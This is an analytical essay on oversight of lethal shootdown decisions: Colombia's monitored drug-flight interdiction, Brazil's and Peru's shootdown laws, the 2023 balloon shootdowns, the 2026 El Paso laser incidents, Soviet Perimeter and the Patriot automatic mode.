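Three American safety monitors followed each mission: one aboard the surveillance plane, one in the command center in Bogotá and one with a US task force in Key West, Florida. If any of them objected, the United States withdrew its people and the surveillance plane until someone resolved the problem. By June 2005 the monitors had objected in ten missions, twice because crews had misapplied the checklist. They also had to suspend a mission if they lost contact with each other, which happened three times. Ten objections is a lot compared with the 48 aircraft the program located in roughly the same period, although some may have come in missions that never found an aircraft.

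An objection did not bind Colombia. Its air force could in principle continue alone, and Washington would then decide whether to suspend its help. Doing so without the United States would have been difficult in practice, because the rules required a surveillance plane to be present and the United States owned the planes in use.

Every year the U.S. president also had to certify to Congress that drug trafficking was an extraordinary threat to Colombia's security, and that Colombia had procedures to protect innocent people, including effective ways to identify and warn an aircraft before anyone fired at it. Without the certification, Americans who helped would lose their legal immunity. In July 2005 a team from several departments spent a week in Colombia and reported full compliance. The State Department led the team and also oversaw the program, so the review was not fully independent.

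### What the Colombian program caught

Force remained common at first under the new checks. A 2004 US embassy cable, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, lists seven Phase I events (interception), five Phase II events (warning shots) and 17 Phase III events (firing at the aircraft) by the end of that August. If each event appears only under the last phase it reached, more than half of the 29 interceptions ended with firing at the aircraft. The program destroyed 18 aircraft in that first year, compared with an average of 16 a year under the old rules. One pilot died when he crashed while trying to land.

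Over a longer period the results were limited. Between October 2003 and July 2005, officials identified about 880 suspicious tracks. The Colombian Air Force pursued about 390 and located 48 aircraft. Soldiers or police took control of 14, four of which were already on the ground when officials identified them as suspicious. GAO counted four arrests and one drug seizure, of 0.6 metric tons of cocaine. The White House reported a higher figure, 2.65 tons seized from aircraft in Colombia in the year to July 2005, perhaps because it counted seizures that GAO did not attribute to the program's missions.

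Figures for a single month suggest that the initial "suspect" label was weak evidence against an aircraft. According to Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005), another embassy cable, radar showed 3,011 tracks over Colombia in May 2005, and officials declared 37 of them suspect. Five turned out to be friendly and one was invalid, so at least one suspect in eight was innocent. The Colombians went after 19 of the remaining 31 but found none, and all 31 went unidentified.

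GAO found that three of the six criteria for calling a track suspicious were subjective. One required operators to judge whether an aircraft had deviated from its flight plan without explanation. In its comments on the report, the State Department replied that experienced operators had used the criteria successfully for years and that the label was only one early step in a long investigation. This defense is fair as long as the later steps can correct a wrong label.

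### Brazil's destruction measure

Brazil's congress amended the aeronautical code in 1998, before Colombia's program restarted, to allow a "destruction measure" against aircraft that the authorities classed as hostile. The government did not issue the decree applying this measure to suspected drug flights until July 2004, and operations began that October. Brazilian legal critics have questioned whether the measure respects due process and the constitutional ban on the death penalty.

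The White House's *Report Relating to the Interdiction of Aircraft Engaged in Illicit Drug Trafficking* (2006) describes the procedure. The air force first tries to identify an irregular flight. If it cannot, it treats the flight as suspect. An interceptor then tries to read the registration, makes contact, and orders the pilot to change course or land. If the pilot refuses, the senior air-defense authority or the head of air operations may approve warning shots. An aircraft becomes "hostile" only if it ignores the warning shots as well, and only the commander of the air force may then authorize firing at it.

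Brazil's procedure also requires a pause after the first burst of fire, which does not appear in the American description of Colombia's procedure. The first burst must be as short as possible, preferably with ammunition that will not make the fuel tanks explode. The interceptor's pilot then reports the effect to the commander, tries to contact the aircraft again if possible, and needs new permission to fire again.

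By February 2006, 16 months after operations began, the US government knew of no case in which the Brazilian Air Force had used lethal force under the program. It reported one death, which happened outside the procedure. In April 2005, Brazilian police fired on a suspected drug plane as it tried to take off and killed the pilot. Brazil's government said the police had acted in self-defense.

Later decrees gave the air force commander similar authority for other situations, including the 2014 World Cup, and some loosened the required procedures. The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 9.646, de 27 de dezembro de 2018* (2018) requires a recording of the communications or images only "whenever possible". It also counts balloons, paragliders and model aircraft as aircraft.

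The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.699, de 29 de outubro de 2025* (2025), issued for the leaders' summit at the COP30 climate conference, went further. In certain listed cases, it presumed that the lesser measures had been exhausted and let the authorities class an aircraft as hostile directly. One case was a hijacked, or possibly hijacked, plane inside the summit's prohibited airspace. Destruction was still a last resort, but officials could treat the warnings as given even if nobody had given them, and a hijacked plane, which Colombia's rules protected, became a possible target.

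### Peru's law of 2015

Peru's Congress voted 89–0 in August 2015 to resume shootdowns. Small planes were thought to carry up to 150 tons of cocaine out of the country each year, about half of national production (Tegel, 2015, *Is Peru's New Anti-Drug Policy Too Tough Even for Washington?*). The bill's author said there were 600 to 1,000 flights a year, according to Digital Journal.

The text of Law 30339, in the Peruvian government's *Normas Legales* (2015), lists 15 kinds of hostile act. Some are serious, such as using a plane to kill people. Others are breaches of aviation rules, such as leaving an assigned corridor or flying below 3,000 feet without permission. None of them is enough by itself to allow a shot:

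- The crew must first go through identification, orders and warning shots, and the aircraft must disobey.
- The commander of air defense operations must declare it hostile and then authorize force.
- The evidence must support a reasonable conclusion that the aircraft is trafficking drugs, illegally carrying weapons or explosives, or being used to cause death or grave harm, unless it is threatening the interceptor's crew.
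- Nobody may declare an aircraft hostile if there is reason to think that it is in an emergency, that hijackers control it, or that it carries passengers who have no part in the hostile act.

The law keeps the international rule against using force on civil aircraft in flight, but it stops treating an aircraft as civil once the commander declares it hostile. An undated draft, the *Proyecto de Ley de Control Vigilancia y Defensa del Espacio Aereo Nacional*, was more explicit, stating that the rule would not apply to hostile aircraft. The argument that a hostile aircraft is no longer civil is weak in international law, because the Chicago Convention excludes only state aircraft, and a smuggler's plane does not become one by ignoring an order.

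The draft would also have banned lethal fire over populated areas in most cases, but the enacted law has no such ban. The law exempts officials who strictly follow the rules from criminal and civil liability, but the state remains liable for harm to people on the ground and to uninvolved passengers.

The United States opposed the law. It argued that Peru had already shown it could fight trafficking without lethal interceptions, according to *Taking to the Skies*, a military law article from the US Air Force JAG Corps. In 2016 a committee of Peru's Congress cited the law as a precedent for bills that would give the armed forces a wider role against drug trafficking in emergency zones.

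American support resumed under a Non-Lethal Air Interdiction Agreement. Diálogo Américas reported that the two governments signed it on 24 August 2023 and that the United States would supply intelligence, training, and radar and aircraft support. Peru's defense minister stressed that interceptions under the agreement would use non-lethal means, according to KSL's *Peru announces air security pact with United States after extended pause*. His assurance applied only to those operations and did not repeal the 2015 law.

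### Real stops and paperwork

| | Colombia, 2003 agreement | Brazil, 2004 procedure | Peru, 2015 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves fire at the aircraft | Head of the air force | Head of the air force | Commander of air defense operations |
| Outside monitor during the mission | Three Americans, any of whom can withdraw US support | None | None |
| Regular review | Annual US certification, with an inspection | Annual US certification, with information after the event | Annual meeting of ministries and the armed forces |

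A step in the procedure is a real safeguard if it lets someone who is not trying to complete the interception end it in time. The American monitors in Colombia are the best example, because they could follow missions and did use their power to end them. The rule about lost contact may be even more robust, because the mission ended by default, without anyone having to persuade others to stop.

In all three countries, the commander can prevent a shootdown by withholding approval, but he bases his decision on what the crew and the command center tell him. Brazil adds some protection by having different officers decide on warning shots and lethal fire. In Peru, the same officer declares the aircraft hostile and approves the shot, so the second decision adds little protection.

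Colombia's calls to the police were closer to a formality. The air force had to telephone them at the start of a mission and again before firing, but otherwise rarely involved them. Insurgents had some control over about 40 percent of the country, and police often could not reach the landing site, so the checklist could show that a call had been made even when no one was going to meet the plane.

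Recordings and annual reviews cannot save an aircraft that has already been shot down, but they can prevent later mistakes. Colombian officials learned from recordings that crews had misapplied the procedures in two missions, and they followed up with the crews. Peru's law also requires recordings that show every step, but it does not assign anyone outside the government to watch them.

The United States could also restrain shootdowns by withholding radar data. In August 2012 the US Southern Command suspended intelligence sharing with Honduras on suspected drug flights. *Latin America's Dangerous Shift to Aerial Shootdown Policies in War on Drugs*, an article from the human-rights research group WOLA, reports that sharing resumed in November, after strict procedures had limited Honduras to warning shots in most cases.

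### Whether the checks let traffickers escape

In its 2004 cable, the embassy in Bogotá described how the stricter rules limited interceptions. Previously, any Colombian Air Force plane could make an interception anywhere in the country. The new rules required a special surveillance plane to be present, which left three aircraft to cover an area the size of Texas and California combined.

The procedure also takes time. GAO heard that a mission usually needed about 25 minutes from first sighting to landing. One type of interceptor took 50 minutes to reach Caruru, a busy trafficking area, and could stay for only 10 minutes before it had to refuel. The suspect aircraft could then keep flying unless another plane had already started the procedure or could take over.

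There is some evidence that the threat of force affects how traffickers behave. In 1994 the United States temporarily stopped giving Peru and Colombia tracking data that could lead to shootdowns, and GAO (1994) found that traffickers moving drugs between the two countries became less evasive. But detection and monitoring flights had also stopped, so the traffickers may have feared being followed as much as being shot down.

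Most of the aircraft that Colombia failed to intercept got away before the stricter checks could matter. Crews never located the aircraft on about 340 of the 390 tracks they pursued. The long-range radar gave no altitude and located aircraft only to within 7 to 10 miles. Crews did not pursue another 141 tracks because they were too far away or too near a border. GAO proposed opening bases closer to the traffic and did not recommend dropping any checks.

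It is also unclear whether more shootdowns would reduce cocaine trafficking. Suspicious flight tracks over Colombia fell from about 49 to 30 a month. Officials credited deterrence, but GAO doubted that the tracks had been counted consistently. The remaining flights moved toward the borders. Officials in Brazil said smugglers had switched to roads. Most Colombian cocaine was believed to leave by sea anyway.

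Since September 2025 the United States has itself attacked boats it suspects of carrying drugs, killing people aboard. The Trump administration claims that the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, whereas the air programs treated trafficking as a crime and aimed to land the plane and arrest the crew. Officials say they use intelligence to identify boats that are trafficking drugs on known smuggling routes. The strikes have not followed the air programs' steps of identifying the craft up close, ordering it to stop and firing warning shots. The statute requiring identification and warning governs American help with other countries' attacks on aircraft, so it does not apply to American attacks on boats.

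## The objects shot down over North America in February 2023

In February 2023, American fighters destroyed three objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. The fighter pilots who flew past the objects could not tell what they were, and the objects had no pilots to warn. Colombia and Brazil had required their crews to identify a suspect aircraft and warn its pilot before anyone fired at it, but neither step was much use against these objects.

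The shootdowns came just after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States in public view. Officials did not want its payload, which was about the size of three school buses, to fall on anyone, so President Biden let the balloon reach the Atlantic before a fighter shot it down on 4 February.

| Date and place | Altitude | Stated reason | Who gave the order | What the official searches recovered |
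|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February, off South Carolina | About 60,000 feet | Chinese surveillance | Biden | Much of the wreckage |
| 10 February, off northern Alaska | 40,000 feet | Hazard to civil flights | Biden | Nothing |
| 11 February, Yukon | About 40,000 feet | Hazard to civil flights | Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, with Biden's agreement | Nothing |
| 12 February, Lake Huron | About 20,000 feet | Hazard to civil flights, and a path near military sites | Biden | Nothing |

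General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD, described the Lake Huron case to reporters that evening (transcript in Erickson 2023, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). Radar picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the border at 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 11 February, and the contact crossed into Montana at 6:00. F-15s from Oregon arrived an hour later, close to dark, but could not find it, and the radar operators then lost it too.

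Overnight an intermittent contact appeared farther east, approaching Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm this. F-16s from Madison followed it over Lake Michigan and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and one shot it down about 15 nautical miles out over Lake Huron.

The first missile missed. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said two days later that it had fallen harmlessly into the lake and that a second missile had hit. VanHerck had not mentioned the miss in his account. He did say that the military had worked with the FAA to clear the airspace and that he had told the pilots to check for boats and other aircraft before firing, precautions that mattered more because the first missile missed.

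### VanHerck's authority and Biden's decision

VanHerck had standing authority to shoot, but it did not cover these objects. He could fire without further permission if an intruder committed a hostile act, such as dropping a bomb, or showed hostile intent, such as maneuvering into an offensive position against American forces. A balloon drifting with the wind does neither. He judged that none of the objects was a military threat, and he expected to still think so after seeing the debris.

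If an unknown object was not hostile, the rules required a wider discussion among officials, sometimes including Canadians. They considered whether the object endangered aircraft, people on the ground or sensitive sites such as missile fields, and then what the falling wreckage might hit. A statement to a Canadian House of Commons committee confirms that all four objects were shot down "at the direction of national leadership".

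The general stayed within the limit on his authority, and Biden had most of a day to decide about the Lake Huron object, whereas Cheney thought he had only a minute or two on September 11. But asking the president helps only if he or his advisers know something the general doesn't, and nobody in Washington knew what the object was either.

One of the criteria, passing near sensitive military sites, was also weak evidence of spying. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defense who briefed with VanHerck, stressed that the objects had done so. But a balloon without propulsion drifts with the wind, so a hobbyist's balloon can pass over missile fields too.

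### Velocity gates

A radar receives echoes from birds, rain and the ground as well as from aircraft, and many radars sort them by speed. An object moving toward or away from the antenna shifts the frequency of the echo, and the processor can discard echoes whose shift is too small to come from an aircraft worth tracking. VanHerck called the settings for this filter velocity gates. He said that if the operators let in everything "from zero speed up to, say, 100", they would see far more, most of it clutter.

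The gate works well against fast aircraft such as bombers and airliners, but badly against a balloon, which moves at about the speed of the wind. Erickson (2023) notes in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* that NORAD had failed to detect four earlier balloons in real time. After the balloon of 4 February, NORAD adjusted some of the gates to show smaller and slower objects. VanHerck thought these adjustments and a heightened alert explained why so many objects had appeared. Dalton was more cautious, saying the radar changes might "at least partly" explain the increase.

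Reporters asked why NORAD had not changed the gates in August 2022, when the administration briefed Congress on Chinese balloons. VanHerck answered that nobody had seen a need to until a balloon crossed the whole country.

He could not say whether similar objects had passed over before. In earlier years, fighter pilots had taken off to investigate radar tracks that were never explained, some of which may have been birds or weather. But as far as he knew, NORAD had never before fired on anything in American airspace. Biden said on 16 February that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky. If so, about as many objects were over North America on 10 February as on 1 February, but radar operators could see more of them and their superiors reacted differently.

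### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 harmless slow objects and 2 hostile ones drift through the airspace every month. With the old radar setting, operators detect 1 percent of the harmless objects and half of the hostile ones. With the new setting, they detect 20 percent of the harmless objects and both hostile ones.

Suppose also that the rule for firing never changes: fighters investigate every alarm, and the president orders them to shoot down whatever they cannot identify. They fail to identify one object in ten, and this rate is the same for harmless and hostile objects.

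| Per month | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects detected | 10 | 200 |
| Hostile objects detected | 1 | 2 |
| Hostile share of all alarms | 1 in 11, or 9% | 2 in 202, or 1% |
| Harmless objects shot down, on average | 1 | 20 |
| Hostile objects shot down, on average | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The new setting no longer misses any hostile objects, but an alarm is now much less likely to indicate one. The fighters destroy a hundred harmless objects for each hostile one, up from ten under the old setting, although nobody relaxed the rule for firing.

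To get back to shooting down one harmless object per month, the pilots would have to identify 199 of the 200 as harmless. They would have to raise their success rate from 90 percent to 99.5 percent with objects so small that VanHerck's pilots could hardly see them.

The result depends on how much each kind of detection improves. In this example, detections of harmless objects rise twentyfold while detections of hostile ones only double. If the old gate had hidden nearly every spy balloon, the new one could instead raise the hostile share of alarms. NORAD's record with the four earlier balloons makes this a serious possibility. Leaving the gates as they were would have been foolish, but a commander who makes a sensor more sensitive should reassess how much evidence an alarm provides, because the old estimate was based on a different set of alarms.

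### What the objects probably were

On 16 February, Biden said intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions. Nothing connected them with the Chinese program or with any other country's surveillance. The searches in Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron ended within about a day of his statement without finding anything, so the official view was an inference from the objects' size and behavior and from the lack of any intelligence about them. By contrast, the government knew the Chinese balloon's country of origin before shooting it down.

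The object shot down over the Yukon may have been a small silver balloon with a solar-powered radio tracker, launched by a hobby club called the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade. *Aviation Week* reported that the balloon sent its last position report on about 10 February from near the west coast of Alaska, at a little under 40,000 feet. A wind model put it over the central Yukon on the 11th, the day an F-22 shot down an object there at about the same height.

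The time, place and altitude all fit, which is hard to explain as coincidence. But a position predicted from wind forecasts can be off by many miles after a day, and a solar-powered tracker that goes silent in the far north in February may only lack sunlight. Nobody can confirm the match without debris, and the club reported its balloon only as missing. The balloon is a plausible explanation for the Yukon object, but it does not identify the other two objects.

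A video of the last shootdown may have since become public. In May 2026 the Pentagon office that studies unexplained sightings posted 46 seconds of infrared footage as All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office's *DOW-UAP-PR071, "USAF ANG F-16C (callsign [CALLSIGN]) Shoots Down UAP over Lake Huron* (2026). In it, something strikes a patch of contrast, which then breaks apart, but the footage doesn't help identify the object. The title came from whoever uploaded the file to a classified network, and the office warned that many files in the collection lack an established chain of custody.

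### The defense of the shootdowns

Officials had better reasons to fire than the outcome suggests. Airliners cruise at 30,000 to 40,000 feet and pass through 20,000 as they climb and descend. The objects were at those heights without a transponder or contact with air traffic control. The Chinese balloon flew well above airliners. Dalton said the smaller objects were shot down sooner because they were lower, where airliners fly, and because their debris would be lighter.

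A later accident supports her concern about collisions. In October 2025 a light weather balloon hit the windshield of a United Airlines jet at about 36,000 feet over Utah, and broken glass cut the pilot. Still, many light balloons fly every day, and such collisions are extremely rare. Shooting at an object is also dangerous, as the stray missile over Lake Huron showed. In the short term, controllers could route airliners around an object while radar was tracking it.

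The jets passed the objects far too fast for the pilots to study them. VanHerck's crews considered using the gun, but they would have had to fly so close to see the target that they might have collided with it or its debris. A radar-guided missile was less likely to hit an object with such a faint radar echo. The crews reasonably chose the heat-seeking AIM-9X because it could follow the contrast between the object and the sky, although destroying an object was a poor way to find out what it was.

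It also matters that the objects carried nobody, because a mistake would only waste a missile, at roughly $400,000 each, and perhaps destroy someone's balloon. Dalton said the president had acted "out of an abundance of caution". Caution can favor shooting when an error kills no one and the object might be a second spy balloon, but it would be reckless to take the same attitude toward an unresponsive business jet.

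Political pressure probably played a part as well. Republicans had just attacked Biden for letting the Chinese balloon cross the country, so he had little to gain by waiting again. When a reporter said the objects seemed to be coming down "faster and faster and faster" and asked whether there was some other threat, Dalton cited their altitude and size. That explanation would account for the speed without politics, and no public document shows that politics decided any of the three cases. But altitude and size do not explain why three harmless objects in a row seemed to need a missile when none had before.

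### What happened to the promised rules

On 16 February, Biden promised a better inventory of unmanned objects in American airspace, better detection, updated rules for launching and operating such objects, and international norms. Officials would also write criteria for deciding when to shoot one down. Congress would see the criteria, but they would stay classified so that adversaries could not exploit them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the criteria would have ruled out shooting down the Yukon object.

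Rules for tracking balloons were slow to change. American regulations exempt the lightest balloons from most requirements, so a hobbyist can launch one without telling anyone. The May 2024 law reauthorizing the FAA ordered the agency to set up a committee to recommend a tracking standard for high-altitude balloons, which would have to continuously transmit their position, altitude and identity. A binding rule could only come after the committee's recommendations.

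There is better evidence that practice changed. In February 2024 NORAD sent fighters to look at a small balloon more than 43,000 feet over Utah. The pilots found that it could not maneuver. NORAD decided with the FAA that it was no danger to flights and let it go. It was apparently a hobby balloon.

### The party balloon at El Paso, February 2026

Three years later another balloon led to a larger disruption. Early in the week of 9 February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a high-energy laser at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The Pentagon had lent them the laser and trained them to use it.

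The FAA had not finished assessing whether the laser was safe around airliners. On the evening of 10 February, the agency ordered the airspace over the city closed for ten days. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that the closure extended 10 nautical miles out and up to about 18,000 feet. The head of the FAA ordered it without consulting the White House or defense officials. The FAA lifted it about eight hours later, after the White House intervened, but medical flights had already had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

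Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the military and the FAA had dealt with a cartel drone. But an unnamed official cited in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) said the officers had shot down what now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon. Demirjian of the *New York Times* also wrote that the target turned out to be a metallic balloon, in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), however, said that "nothing was hit".

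The target was probably a balloon, since several outlets reported this from their own, mostly anonymous, sources. It is less certain that the laser brought it down. The officers may also have been able to see what it was. A reporter interviewed by Texas Standard, who had examined the laser's optics, guessed that they knew. He added that, according to the Army, adversaries sometimes use Mylar balloons as decoys. If so, officers who recognized a balloon would still have to decide whether to fire.

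### A drone at Fort Hancock, and who may fire

About two weeks later, soldiers used the laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* quotes the agencies' joint description of it as a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace. FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites a preliminary internal report that found CBP had not told the military it was flying there. One message would have prevented the false alarm, as it would have with the Kentucky governor's plane in 2004.

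Separate statutes let the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy act against drones that threaten facilities under their protection. CBP is part of Homeland Security, so it had its own legal basis in addition to the Pentagon's permission to use the laser. All these departments must coordinate with the FAA, but they disagreed about what that means. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon nominee, told the Senate that 14 months of coordination preceded the El Paso episode and that the law did not require the FAA's approval. In her request for an investigation, Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out that the same law calls for a risk assessment with the FAA before anyone uses the authority (Duckworth, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell concluded in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the deployment "likely violated the law".

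The Pentagon had loosened its own rules shortly before. Guidance that the defense secretary signed on 8 December 2025 replaced about ten older memoranda. Base commanders may now act beyond the fence line, according to *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Unauthorized surveillance of a protected site counts as a threat, and a commander may judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances". The department's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* adds that the guidance omits "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders more flexibility.

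VanHerck's standing authority in 2023 required a hostile act or hostile intent, and a drifting object showed neither. A base commander can now act on a much lower threshold without asking the president. That authority is easier to defend for a small drone, which can reach its target in seconds, than for a balloon that takes a day to cross three states. But both Texas incidents began with a mistaken identification, and a broader definition of a threat makes it more likely that someone will fire after such a mistake.

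Congress also agreed in December 2025 to let more law enforcement agencies take down drones if they train for it. The Associated Press's *What to know about the counter drone technology* suggested that this could make episodes like the one in El Paso more common.

### The laser returns to the border

The Pentagon and the FAA tested the laser in New Mexico in March 2026 and signed a safety agreement on 10 April. In the joint announcement, reposted as FAA (2026), the FAA's head said the systems "do not present an increased risk to the flying public". An agency official told Demirjian that the risk would be minimal even if the beam touched an airplane. The tests addressed what the laser might do to an airliner, but could not show whether its operators would recognize a party balloon or a friendly drone.

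Troops began using an Army version on 24 August. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026) reports that this version disabled 11 drones in ten days, out of about 400 that US forces had disabled by various means through August. Military officials told CBS News that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75 percent (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). The military supplied these figures and decided which drones were "cartel-linked". It may well be right, but officials had also sounded certain about the cartel drone at El Paso.

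In November, five departments signed an unpublished memorandum on testing and deploying counter-drone systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), the FAA will quickly review each proposed system and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it is still not satisfied, it can restrict the airspace, as it did at El Paso.

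## Automatic triggers in the Soviet Perimeter system and in air-defense batteries

The officers who fired a laser at a balloon near El Paso had to identify it themselves, and they decided it was a drone. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders, relied on sensors for at least part of that kind of judgment. In an American Patriot battery, which defends against aircraft and missiles, a computer classifies whatever the radar detects. Depending on the setting, the battery either waits for a soldier's approval or fires automatically unless a soldier stops it.

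### How Perimeter was supposed to work

David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a "decapitation" strike in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to base Pershing II missiles in Europe. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist, got the job of perfecting a troubled, "partially automatic" system for launching missiles if such a strike succeeded. The system went on combat duty in 1985.

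The fullest early description in English is by the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He gives this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the station to work without further orders.
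2. Electronic devices check for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If both conditions hold, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets at those sites, which carry radio transmitters, record the order and launch themselves.
5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets transmit the order directly to the nuclear missiles below, which launch without any help from their crews.

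The Soviets rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual. The relay worked, but no peacetime exercise could test how the sensors would behave in a nuclear attack.

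### Who could still refuse

In the popular "dead hand" story, a machine detects an attack and destroys the enemy with nobody left to stop it. One Soviet general, Varfolomei Korobushin, described something close to this in a December 1992 interview. He was a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces and had been responsible for their control systems. According to a summary based on notes in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would launch the command rockets, so nobody needed to push a button.

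General Andrian Danilevich contradicted Korobushin. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes Danilevich as saying that the Soviets explored automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. The Soviets also had a way to launch the command rockets by hand. Several other interviewees sided with Korobushin and said the automatic trigger was in place, to be switched on only in a crisis.

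According to Hoffman's book, which draws heavily on Yarynich, a crew of duty officers in a deep bunker would launch the command rockets if the leadership had given permission in advance, communication links to the leadership had failed, and the sensors had registered nuclear explosions.

| Account | What happens after activation | Could anyone still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Sensors launch the command rockets | No |
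| Blair | Equipment composes and sends the order, and a small team carries out mechanical steps | Perhaps, by not carrying out the steps |
| Hoffman, from Yarynich | Duty officers launch the command rockets | Yes |
| Danilevich | The Soviets dropped the automatic trigger, so someone launches the command rockets by hand | Yes |

A crew of some kind seems more likely than an empty bunker, because Yarynich worked on the system and Blair's sources also described people at the radio station. But Korobushin was well placed to know, and he may have been describing a later or planned version. No public document settles the question. In all four accounts, someone in authority had to act before an attack could trigger the system. In Blair's version, it was the missile crews in the field who lost the chance to refuse, because they could do nothing to stop the launch.

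It's also hard to say how free the officers in Hoffman's version would have been to refuse. Everything they could observe would have indicated that their country had just suffered a nuclear attack. They would have had instructions for responding, but nobody would have been left to punish them for refusing.

### The crisis switch and the two conditions

When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system by accident, he answered that it was not on. Keeping it off in peacetime guards well against earthquakes but gives less protection if officials wrongly believe war is near. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defense department and joined the same interview, said his department had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. No public evidence shows that anyone activated Perimeter in those years,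 most of which came before it entered service. But a rule that allows activation in a crisis depends on how officials define a crisis, and they would switch the system on when they were most ready to believe an attack was happening.

Requiring two conditions lowers the risk of a false launch as long as they fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that during a crisis the chance of a false explosion signal is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a broken link is 1 in 100. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could set off the sensors and destroy the link. The chance of a false launch would then be at least as high as the chance of that accident. The sensors also could not identify whose weapon had exploded, and the response would be a massive salvo.

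RAND treats a false indication by Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. Another is a false alarm from an early-warning system, and Perimeter may have somewhat reduced that risk. Korobushin recalled that Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before the missiles landed, but that officers did not consider an attack confirmed until radar picked it up with about 14 minutes left. The launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site. Soviet leaders might therefore have had only about ten minutes to decide, and they would have expected to die if they waited. A leader who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether anything exploded. The argument is good, but it assumes that a frightened leader would have trusted an untested machine to retaliate.

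Blair compares Perimeter with American pre-delegation, which he says depended on similar conditions but gave the decision to commanders. The difference may have been smaller before October 1968, if the American instructions did order a full nuclear response.

### How a Patriot battery classified its targets

As far as anyone outside Russia knows, Perimeter has never fired in war, but Patriot batteries have, and they shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

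The Patriot's computer classifies a radar track by its flight profile, including speed, altitude and angle of descent. Operators see its conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically if it is working. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a track that does not answer looks more like an enemy.

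John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, so the computer's classification of a target is the basis for a standing permission. In automatic mode, the classification is an automatic trigger, so the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In either mode, an operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points where operators could adjust the computer's reasoning without taking over completely.

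The engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything incoming there would have been hostile, and a wrong shot would have mattered little by comparison. Patriots work in airspace crowded with friendly planes. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews against using automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct each step of the engagement. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automation, but he says it had no effect.

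The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reported that about 60 American and allied Patriot units took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, eight with clear success and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for each missile. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. At an error rate of one in a million, two or three such mistakes would be likely. The real number of sightings was lower, but the board thought it was still in the millions.

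### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

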